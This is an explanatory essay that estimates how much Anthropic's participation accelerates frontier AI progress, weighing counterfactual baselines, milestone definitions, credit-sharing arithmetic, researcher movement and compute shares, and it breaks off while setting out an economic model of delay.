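# Estimating how much a safety-focused developer accelerates overall AI progress

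## The argument that turns on this estimate

A safety-focused developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems and gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for doing so. Anthropic, an American company that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, is the main example. OpenAI's founders gave similar reasons for starting it in 2015. People who worry about AI disagree over whether such companies make the world safer, and much of the disagreement is about how much sooner powerful AI arrives because these companies take part.

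Anthropic is open about the tension in its position. In October 2026 it filed the prospectus for its initial public offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with a commitment on the cover to developing AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning later in the prospectus that the technology Anthropic sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

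### Models, compute and timelines

AI models are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts those settings repeatedly until the model does well on a huge body of text and on practice tasks. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes, and it is expensive because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

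Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists training data, computation and better algorithms as the three ingredients of progress. Some of Anthropic's staff had noticed in the mid-2010s that the computation used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size and training data grow. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

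A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. GPT-3 was one in 2020 but stopped being one long ago. "The frontier" also refers to the handful of companies that build such models.

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some milestone, often transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. When people say a company is "shortening timelines", they usually mean that the milestone itself will come sooner, rather than that forecasts of it have changed. If the milestone arrives at date T with the developer in the world and would have arrived at date T′ without the developer, the acceleration is T′ − T, measured in months. Even after the milestone arrives, only T can be observed.

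### The argument in premises

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, describe the company's existence as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to less careful ones. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

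- Others will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
- A careful developer at the frontier can do good that others cannot do, or would not.
- Its presence brings powerful AI forward only a little.

The passage in the constitution covers the claims about others and about doing good, but not the claim about speed. The word "regardless" addresses only whether powerful AI arrives, though it can seem to cover speed too, which makes the omission easy to miss. Someone could accept that rivals would have reached transformative AI by 2034 and still consistently believe that Anthropic's entry moved the date to 2031.

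The case for a safety-focused developer building advanced AI depends heavily on the claim that others will build it anyway. In his November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith wrote that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

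Since Carlsmith wrote, it has become somewhat less clear that rivals would press on whatever happened. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of some of the other large companies had joined him. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agreeing that everybody should slow down together is a much smaller concession than slowing down because one competitor has left. Anthropic made the same distinction in its own commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to act alone only in giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and left limits on the pace of progress to coordination among companies and governments.

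Anthropic's original case for the claim about doing good was scientific. In 2023 it argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger, if the danger is real, would also have to come from large models. Amodei now puts more weight on influence over other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

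These premises are in tension, because the better the evidence that Anthropic changes what its rivals do, the harder it is to assume that it doesn't affect their speed. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety measures because they compete with it for staff and customers, the same competition gives them a reason to match its models. Amodei grants that the race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the critics' case in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's racing induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He adds that a company can run the race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it works less powerfully from there.

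### A claim with a size

How much a safety-focused developer speeds up AI progress is an empirical question about cause and effect. The answer might be three weeks or three years, and the developer's good intentions have no bearing on it. The size of the effect matters by Anthropic's own standards, because Amodei wrote in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. How many months of acceleration the safety benefits could justify is a separate question, but nobody can begin to answer it without a rough estimate of how large the acceleration is.

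One developer can speed up the whole field through at least four channels. Its researchers use its chips to improve its own models. Its techniques reach other developers through papers, products, departing staff or copied outputs (spillover). Its fundraising and sales encourage investors to put more money into AI. Its releases can provoke rivals into releasing their own models sooner. Some of these channels can also slow the field, since a researcher or chip that goes to Anthropic is one that a rival does not get.

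Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Keeping research private limits the spread of techniques, and holding back a model gives rivals less reason to speed up. Neither does much to limit investment in AI, which the company's strategy encourages. Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to the mission, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

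### Who believes what

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, has argued that the effect is small. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, he expects only "a slight slowing down" even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He thinks too many of the other players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and that they would see Anthropic's withdrawal as good news for their own recruiting. He would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal, but he thinks that slowing it slightly in this way would be a bad trade.

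Carlsmith reaches the same conclusion with more visible doubt. He lists worse racing and shorter timelines among the harms, but judges that the good Anthropic is positioned to do outweighs its marginal contribution to them, meaning the difference it makes while other companies carry on. He feels worse about the present landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic. In footnotes, he warns against relying on that exercise, because it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and because the company may do harm by absorbing so many safety-minded people. He is "less sure than I'd like to be that Anthropic is net good". He also grants that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful role in accelerating AI in the past, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example.

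The harshest critics use that history to argue that Anthropic's founders sped up AI twice. In their account, the founders first pushed to train far larger language models at OpenAI and published the recipe, which drew the attention of researchers at Google, Meta and elsewhere. They then started a second company that competed on capability while presenting itself as the careful one. On this view, each step lost so much time that no later safety work could make up for it. Some critics guess that OpenAI's existence alone brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Much of the charge concerns work done before Anthropic existed, so whether that work counts toward Anthropic's effect depends on whether the estimate imagines a world without the company or one without its founders.

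The estimates range from "slight" to "years", and both ends are judgements rather than measurements. Outsiders have no calculation to check, so the interests of the people judging matter more. Karnofsky is an employee of Anthropic, and his wife is its president and one of its co-founders. The introduction to his 2025 interview notes that this gives him a big financial stake in the company and makes it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he works. An earlier 80,000 Hours interview included his reminder that the marriage gave him conflicts of interest, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Carlsmith wrote as he was about to join Anthropic. He named Anthropic equity as a possible source of distorted incentives, said that he already held various public stocks that rise and fall with AI, and planned to stay financially comfortable even if all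 of these holdings lost value. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but spoke only for himself. Both men also helped write the constitution that describes the "calculated bet". Both volunteered these facts, and none of this makes them wrong, but their agreement with each other, and with Anthropic, counts for less than agreement among people with nothing at stake.

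### Anthropic's position in late 2026

Most of these arguments date from when Anthropic was smaller. In July 2025, Wiblin called it one of "maybe five top players", and it is now arguably the leader.

Anthropic has a small lead over its closest competitors. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and combines the results into a single index, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. The best model with open weights, meaning one whose numerical settings the developer publishes or plans to publish, had 46. Three weeks later, Anthropic's new model ranked first of 74 with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close behind with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

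The commercial change is larger. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) traces Anthropic's annualised revenue from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Its sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). By the end of October, annualised revenue was about $81 billion. The company had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at the October rate.

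A follower's models do not change the date on which AI first reaches a milestone, because another company gets there first. A follower can affect that date only through other companies, by pressing them from behind, competing for their staff and drawing money into the industry. A leader also advances the frontier itself and shows everyone else what is possible. With a lead this thin, that direct effect may still be modest. Without Claude Fable 5.2, the frontier would fall back only to an OpenAI model that came out the same month. The thin lead does not limit Anthropic's effect on investment and rivals in the same way, and a judgement from the middle of 2025 is a poor guide to that effect now that the company has this much revenue and computing power on order.

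Anthropic's plans could widen the gap further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that the core of the business depends on AI that builds better AI, and that the company warns it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. Amodei believes that using AI to build better AI has been driving much faster progress across the industry since about the summer of 2026.

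## Choosing the world to compare with

Acceleration is a milestone's date without the developer minus its date with the developer, and it is negative if the developer slowed the field down. Nobody can observe the first date, and estimating it requires deciding what "without the developer" means and which milestone to use. People who disagree about Anthropic have often made these decisions differently, so some of their apparent disagreement comes from answering different questions.

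The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* gives two quite different answers. Anthropic's current work shortens timelines "at least a little", but not that much, while Dario Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic "probably did significantly shorten timelines". These answers are consistent because the first compares with a world in which Anthropic stops now, and the second with one in which the company never existed and Amodei never scaled up the GPT models.

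### What "without Anthropic" could mean

At least four alternative worlds come up in these arguments:

- Nobody founds Anthropic, and its founders scatter or leave AI.
- Nobody founds Anthropic, and its founders stay at OpenAI.
- Anthropic exists until today and then stops building frontier models.
- Anthropic keeps training frontier models but doesn't release them.

GPT-3 exists in all four worlds, so comparing with them can't show how much Anthropic's founders accelerated AI progress by working on it. That estimate requires a fifth world, in which the founders never worked on language models.

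If Anthropic had never been founded, its staff would still be around, so Carlsmith insists on considering what all of them would be doing instead. Removing Anthropic would slow AI progress only a little if they would be building models for OpenAI or Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), but a lot if they would be doing safety research at a university. Samin says in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making models more capable but would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to Samin, they make an exception for Anthropic because they think the world is better off with it at the frontier. If Samin is right, these people would not simply have done the same job elsewhere.

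A commenter who replied to Samin thinks almost everything would have gone ahead without Anthropic, because investors would still pay for research and researchers would still do it for money. In the commenter's words, "Anthropic was just the middleman". Samin and the commenter could both be partly right, since a company can employ dozens of reluctant researchers alongside many more who would happily have joined a rival. But the commenter assumes that investors would have put in the same amount of money without Anthropic asking for it, which is one of the main points in dispute.

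The most realistic version of a world without Anthropic is probably one in which its founders stayed at OpenAI. Some forum participants argue that no other company in that world would be remotely competitive with OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders were responsible for much of OpenAI's success with the GPT models. On this view, the alternative to Anthropic is a stronger OpenAI, perhaps with only Google DeepMind also at the frontier, and critics are wrong to use a baseline that removes Anthropic and changes nothing else.

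It isn't clear whether the field would have moved faster or slower if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. Researchers there would have had more computing power each and wouldn't have duplicated each other's work, but OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry. The forum participants also disagree about whether another company would have filled the gap by hiring people away from the leading laboratories. Some think that newer companies such as xAI and Inflection took off only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified competition, while others think that ChatGPT would have been enough to get them started. Because the founders chose to leave, a world in which they stay also needs some change at OpenAI that would have kept them there, and that change might itself have affected OpenAI's speed.

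If the comparison is with a world where Anthropic stops today, everything it has already done is the same in both worlds and cancels out. This includes what rivals have learned from it and any enthusiasm it has given investors. The estimate then covers only its future effect, which depends on how it stops. If it closes, its researchers and computing power go to whoever wants them. Carlsmith describes a different exit, in which Anthropic turns entirely to advocacy or to safety research that it publishes. Its staff then stay out of the race unless a competitor hires them away.

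The estimate also depends on what the other companies do next. Anthropic assumes that they would carry on. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage the risks of its models, argues that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. This argument is more about safety than about dates, since a pause could delay transformative AI and still leave it to developers with weaker safeguards.

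*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a forum post from 2026, makes the opposite assumption. Its author imagines Anthropic stopping capabilities work for three months, moving all its effort to safety and letting outsiders verify the pause. The author expects this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". But a company that promises to stop if all the others do hasn't promised to stop when only one does. The post's main precedent is Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model to selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly straight away. That decision caught the attention of governments, and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute. This is some evidence that politicians respond to costly signals, but not much evidence that competitors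 slow down. One commenter thought that Anthropic could pause unilaterally only once and that other developers were very unlikely to follow. Another thought a pause would have a better chance of spreading later, when more researchers at more companies are worried.

The world in which Anthropic trains models without releasing them has a precedent, since the company did this with the first version of Claude in 2022. Comparing with that world separates the effect of a release from the effect of the research behind it. *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative* tries to do this for a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. It counts harm from leaks against the research rather than the release, because employees can talk at parties or take jobs elsewhere even if their company never releases anything. A release also lets rivals see what the model does and guess how its developer trained it. The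 author leaves out anything that Google's Gemini Ultra had already shown, because rivals would have known about it without Claude 3. For what is left, the author could imagine an effect of three months on timelines at worst.

### Which milestone

The Claude 3 post doesn't specify which milestone the three months are measured to. This omission is common, and it matters because the same developer can have a large effect on the date of one milestone and none on another.

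The date of a product release is easy to look up, but it depends heavily on what a single company decides to do. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, some months after Anthropic had trained its unreleased first Claude. If the milestone is a chatbot of this kind that anyone can use, it arrived in November. If it is a model good enough to run such a chatbot, it had probably arrived months earlier. Had OpenAI decided not to launch ChatGPT, the public chatbot would have come later, perhaps much later, while the date of the capable model would have stayed where it was. (How much of the later investment in AI goes back to ChatGPT is a separate quarrel.)

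Capability levels are closer to what people worry about, but a developer can reach one long before the public sees it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Dating that capability by public releases would put it too late. The article also mentions OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI chose that milestone and decided when it had reached it, so an outsider would struggle to say when a rival reached it.

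An estimate based on capability levels also has to specify who must reach the level. If the danger comes from the first system to reach it, the relevant date is when the leading developer does so. If the danger comes from many companies and governments having such systems, the relevant date is later, and Anthropic's effect on the followers matters more.

The argument about Anthropic is ultimately about transformative AI, which is also the milestone with the vaguest definition and the least evidence. Releasing a product six months earlier could bring transformative AI forward by six months, or by more or less, so an estimate for the product release can't simply be reused for transformative AI.

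### Why the effects of single developers don't add up

People also talk about what "the labs" have done together. Their joint effect generally isn't the sum of the effects found by removing one developer at a time.

Suppose, using fictional numbers, three equally good developers are working towards a milestone, with a slower field behind them. The slower field alone would take 120 months to reach it. With one of the three developers it would take 60 months, with two 48, and with all three 42.

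If one of the three developers drops out, the milestone moves from 42 months to 48. The staff of each company can therefore truthfully say that their company brings it forward by only 6 months, and the three effects add up to 18. But if all three drop out, the milestone moves to 120 months, a delay of 78. The other 60 months don't appear in any company's individual figure because the developers largely do the same work. If one leaves, the other two still do most of it, and it goes undone only if all three leave.

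For some purposes, people want to divide the 78 months among the three developers. The Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit, gives each developer its average contribution across every possible order of arrival. The first to arrive saves 60 months, the second saves 12 and the third saves 6. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and third in two, so its share is (60 + 12 + 6) / 3 = 26 months.

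| What someone wants to know | Comparison | Months |
|---|---|---|
| How much later is the milestone if one developer quits and the others carry on? | 48 − 42 | 6 |
| How much later if two quit? | 60 − 42 | 18 |
| How much later if all three quit? | 120 − 42 | 78 |
| What is each developer's equal share of the joint effect? | 78 / 3 | 26 |

A company deciding on its own whether to quit needs the 6-month figure, while governments negotiating a halt for all three companies need the 78-month one. The 26-month figure is for assigning blame or credit, and no combination of companies quitting would delay the milestone by that amount in this example. It also doesn't account for the order in which the companies appeared. If blame followed that order, the pioneer would get 60 months and the latest arrival 6, which would favor Anthropic much more than an equal split.

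The 48-month figure depends on the answer to Carlsmith's question about the staff. If the researchers from the company that quits all joined the other two companies, the milestone might take 44 months instead, and the effect of removing one developer would fall from 6 months to 2.

The sum of the separate effects can also be too high. Suppose there are only two companies, and each hurries only when the other is close behind. The milestone takes 48 months if both exist and 60 months otherwise. Removing either company delays the milestone by 12 months, and so does removing both, but those separate effects add up to 24 months. Critics who think Anthropic matters mainly because it frightens OpenAI have something like this in mind.

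These distinctions help explain Anthropic's public statements about pausing. Fortune (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as saying in February that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors continued. By June, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Someone could hold both positions without hypocrisy if they believed that stopping would have little effect unless all the developers did it, in which case the effect would be large.

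A joint effect always depends on who is left out of the group. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters why he opposed an American pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the example, this amounts to claiming that without the three developers, the field behind them would reach the milestone in much less than 120 months.

In a footnote, Carlsmith also discusses a philosophical objection to using the 6-month figure even when a company decides alone. The race could be seen as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody raced. On some theories of rational choice, a player in that position should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, which here would mean counting 78 months. Carlsmith isn't persuaded, because some of the actual participants seem to intend to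 race regardless, so their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the way the argument requires. If only one of the other two developers would reason as Anthropic does, the right figure would be 18 months.

### If the three leading developers stopped together

One participant in a forum argument about Anthropic guessed that timelines would lengthen by 5 to 10 years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, reasoning that nobody else pursues general AI nearly as effectively. In their view, the other companies are mostly putting on a show, following the leaders or pursuing dead ends. Their example was o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had been playing with the idea, but everyone put serious resources into it only after OpenAI demonstrated it publicly.

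The guessed delay of 5 to 10 years is a joint figure, like the 78 months, and it starts from today. We can infer very little from it about what would happen if only Anthropic stopped. Dividing it by three gives 20 to 40 months, but that is an equal share of the credit, not a forecast. If the proportions in the fictional example held, one company stopping alone would cause a delay of about 5 to 9 months. Other proportions are just as consistent with the guess, including ones in which Anthropic's effect is close to zero.

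The same participant thought that getting any one of the three to stop would still be significant, as a step towards getting all three to stop. A related argument from a forum is that a race with one fewer company is easier to end, because fewer companies have to drop out. In the fictional example, the first departure delays the milestone by 6 months, and the departure of the other two would then delay it by another 72. If one company's exit created even a one-in-ten chance that both of the others followed, the expected delay would rise from 6 months to 13.2. Most of the value of stopping would then come from the chance that the others follow, and someone who thinks that chance is negligible will see hardly any value in stopping. How likely the others are to follow is probably the main crux between people who want Anthropic to stop unilaterally and people who think it would be pointless.

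The figure of 5 to 10 years is one person's guess, and it depends on how good the rest of the field would be with nobody to follow. The scores of the best open-weight models show that other developers can stay fairly close behind a leader, but not how fast they would move without one. The estimate also requires an assumption about what would happen to the three companies' employees and chips, since Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would presumably want both.

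### Histories in which the leading developers never existed

Stopping the three developers now would differ from removing them from the beginning, as the fictional *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* does. In the story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist, and hardly anybody takes general AI seriously. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still develop language models, but as dull business software, which the public discovers in a "productivity spring" of 2025. The first model with a trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) appears years later than it really did. The companies then notice that larger models work better and start spending billions on them, using 2027 chips instead of 2024 ones. By the end of the story, they have mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, but have thought much less about safety.

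If the story is accurate, the amount of acceleration depends on the milestone. The three companies together brought early milestones, such as the trillion-parameter model, forward by years, but brought the most advanced systems forward by almost no time. Both estimates use the same alternative world.

The author acknowledges that "none of this is evidence". The story removes the early warnings about AI risk as well as three companies, so it can't isolate the effect of the developers. It also helps the late starters by having ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, license its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others during the pandemic, under pressure from European regulators. Many more factories can then make AI chips when demand arrives. Nothing about a world without OpenAI makes this licensing likely, and without it the industry would have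 more trouble catching up by 2027.

Forum participants have debated the same point outside fiction. One side says that if nobody had scaled up language models early, chips would have kept improving anyway, and progress would have been much faster once scaling began. The other side replies that the race after ChatGPT is one reason Nvidia and its suppliers invested so heavily in better chips and more factories. A world without the race would therefore have had worse chips, though the person who made this point admitted they did not know how to model the effect.

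The guess about stopping the three developers now is a delay of 5 to 10 years, while the story in which they never existed ends with almost none. This is odd, because companies that carry on after a halt today already know that large language models work, while those in the story have to find out for themselves. Some of the difference arises because the companies in the story have more than a decade to do so. The rest seems to come from what each writer believes about the other companies. The forum participant thinks they need somebody to follow, and the story's author thinks that "someone still eventually notices scaling works".

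## The developer's own researchers and computing power

Anthropic adds to AI progress most directly by employing researchers and giving them chips. If it disappeared, rivals would hire some of the researchers and rent some of the chips. Other researchers would find different work, and some would never have entered AI if nobody had founded Anthropic. Frontier AI progress would lose only the contribution of the researchers and chips that rivals didn't take on, which Karnofsky thinks would be small.

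### Karnofsky's thought experiment

When Wiblin asked Karnofsky in July 2025 what would happen if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky replied that progress would slow, mostly because people who now work on making models more capable would stop. He then considered a more extreme case, in which everyone who shares his worries stays away from AI companies. He expects the remaining companies to take all of the money and many of the researchers. Progress would then be slightly slower, because the field would lose the people who work on capabilities out of concern for safety.

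Compared with removing only Anthropic, this scenario also takes worried researchers away from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it lets Anthropic employees who don't share the worries continue their work at a rival. It also assumes that investors would put in the same amount of money, which is a separate dispute.

Karnofsky gave no figure for how much capabilities work these people do, and the answer depends heavily on it. Samin claimed that dozens of people at Anthropic would refuse to do the same job at a rival. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports on an analysis by the British data company Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Dozens of people would be well under 1% of that group.

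But a head count can mislead, since fairly few people have experience training frontier models. In 2019, Karnofsky's experiment would have removed several of the people who worked out the scaling laws and then led the training of GPT-3, which would probably have had more than a slight effect. His conclusion is more plausible for 2025, when many more people knew how to do this work.

### Where researchers come from and where they go

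Researchers often move between the leading AI companies, which suggests that rivals could absorb many of Anthropic's. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki. If those who chose Anthropic had instead gone to other employers in the same proportions as the rest, nearly half would have joined Meta or OpenAI. Some might instead have stayed at Google, but most would probably still be working on AI.

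Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly for cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and partly for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Researchers who move for money would presumably accept a good offer from another company if Anthropic closed.

Some researchers who leave a big company start their own instead of joining another. In August 2026, Google's long-time chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. If Anthropic's best researchers did something similar, they would still work in AI, but probably with far fewer chips for a while.

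Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the venture capital firm SignalFire, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire expected some of this shift because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff, but was surprised by its size. The ratios describe where people prefer to work when Anthropic is an option, not what the same people would do without that option.

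Few people leave Anthropic, so there is little direct evidence about where they would go. SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Zeki's more recent figures show a wider gap. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3.

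Fast growth inflates these last ratios, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, and OpenAI's by 97%. Combining each growth rate with the hiring ratio, a company that started the year with 100 researchers would lose about 7 at Anthropic's rates and about 21 at OpenAI's. (This is rough, because the growth rates cover several years and the hiring ratios only one.)

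Departures from smaller companies offer some evidence about what happens when researchers leave. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Lilian Weng announced in July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines, the AI startup she co-founded. Within days, The Information reported that she was going back to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve future AI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave the startup within a year. This shows how quickly a large company can hire an experienced researcher, but Weng was returning to a former employer, whereas Anthropic's founders chose to leave OpenAI and the people Samin describes would refuse to work there.

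### Safety researchers who join an AI company

Hiring a researcher from OpenAI adds to Anthropic's research but subtracts from OpenAI's. When Anthropic hires someone from a university safety group or a charity to work on capabilities, no rival loses a researcher, so all of that person's work is extra progress. An equally good researcher therefore accelerates AI more if they would otherwise have done safety work outside the industry than if they would otherwise have built models for OpenAI.

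Anthropic is unusually good at attracting such people because it offers them a safety-related reason to join. Karnofsky, for example, joined from a grantmaker. He thinks working at a company like Anthropic will be the best way for many people to reduce the risks from AI, although he also thinks outside groups can have just as much impact. In the interview with Wiblin, he listed 39 projects he would like people to work on, many of which they could do inside an AI company.

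How much these people speed up AI depends on what they work on once they arrive. Work on preventing people from planting hidden loyalties in a model probably adds very little to its abilities. Another of Karnofsky's projects, training AI systems to do alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), could add much more, because a model that is good at designing and running alignment experiments is probably also useful for other AI research. Safety research can also make a product easier to sell. An estimate should therefore give Anthropic's safety researchers some weight, but less than it would give the same number of capabilities researchers.

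Carlsmith worries about Anthropic absorbing so many safety-minded people, partly because their work there may speed up AI progress and partly because the outside world loses what they would have contributed elsewhere. An estimate of acceleration in months leaves out that loss, because it makes the world less prepared for transformative AI without changing when it arrives.

Anthropic also attracts scientists from other fields. In June 2026 it hired John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. If the three now work on general models and would otherwise have stayed in biology, their move adds to frontier research. But Google had already moved most of the researchers behind the AlphaFold paper to other projects, including its general-purpose Gemini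 models, so some of these hires might have done frontier research at Google anyway.

### Anthropic's share of the chips

Anthropic used about a fifth of the leading companies' computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and the resources behind it, estimates five companies' computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares below follow from its central estimates.

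| Company | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 10% |

Epoch AI is 90% confident that Anthropic's figure was between 842,000 and 1,717,000, which would be about 15% to 26% of the total if the other estimates are right.

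The share has probably risen since then. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. This comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's relative spending, because a fast-growing company spends at a higher rate late in the year than its average for the year. Still, some outside forecasters expected the two companies to end the year with about the same electrical capacity, 5 to 6 gigawatts each.

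Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips, mainly from Amazon and Google, so if it closed, the owners would look for new customers. It also rents from a direct competitor, xAI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Without Anthropic, xAI might have used these chips to train its own models, or rented them to someone else.

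Other companies would probably want the chips. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely causes. If so, Anthropic's demand was already slowing some other developers by making their research more expensive, and they could afford to do more if Anthropic left.

If Anthropic gave up its chips, not all of them would go to frontier research. The five leading companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the rest went to uses such as recommending videos and running smaller models. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run its products, and if it took over many of Anthropic's customers, it would need many of Anthropic's chips to serve them. Rivals might well take up most of the chips but replace a smaller share of Anthropic's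 research.

### From lost research to a later date

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides a formula for how much a cut in research compute delays a milestone. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a period that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, the pace of progress depends on how good the current models are at helping with research and on how much compute the developer puts into research. The formula is:

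e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀ / x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

- T is the length of the period in months, which is what the formula is for.
- x is the share of the developer's compute that goes to capability research.
- x₀ is the share at full speed, which Gan sets at 50%.
- T₀ is the length of the period at full speed, 18 months.
- ε is the research elasticity, the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a one percent rise in research compute. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times the compute gives only twice the pace.
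- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, meaning research compute raised to the power ε. Gan assumes that compute doubles every 6 months. With ε at 0.5, research capacity then doubles every 12, and γ is ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

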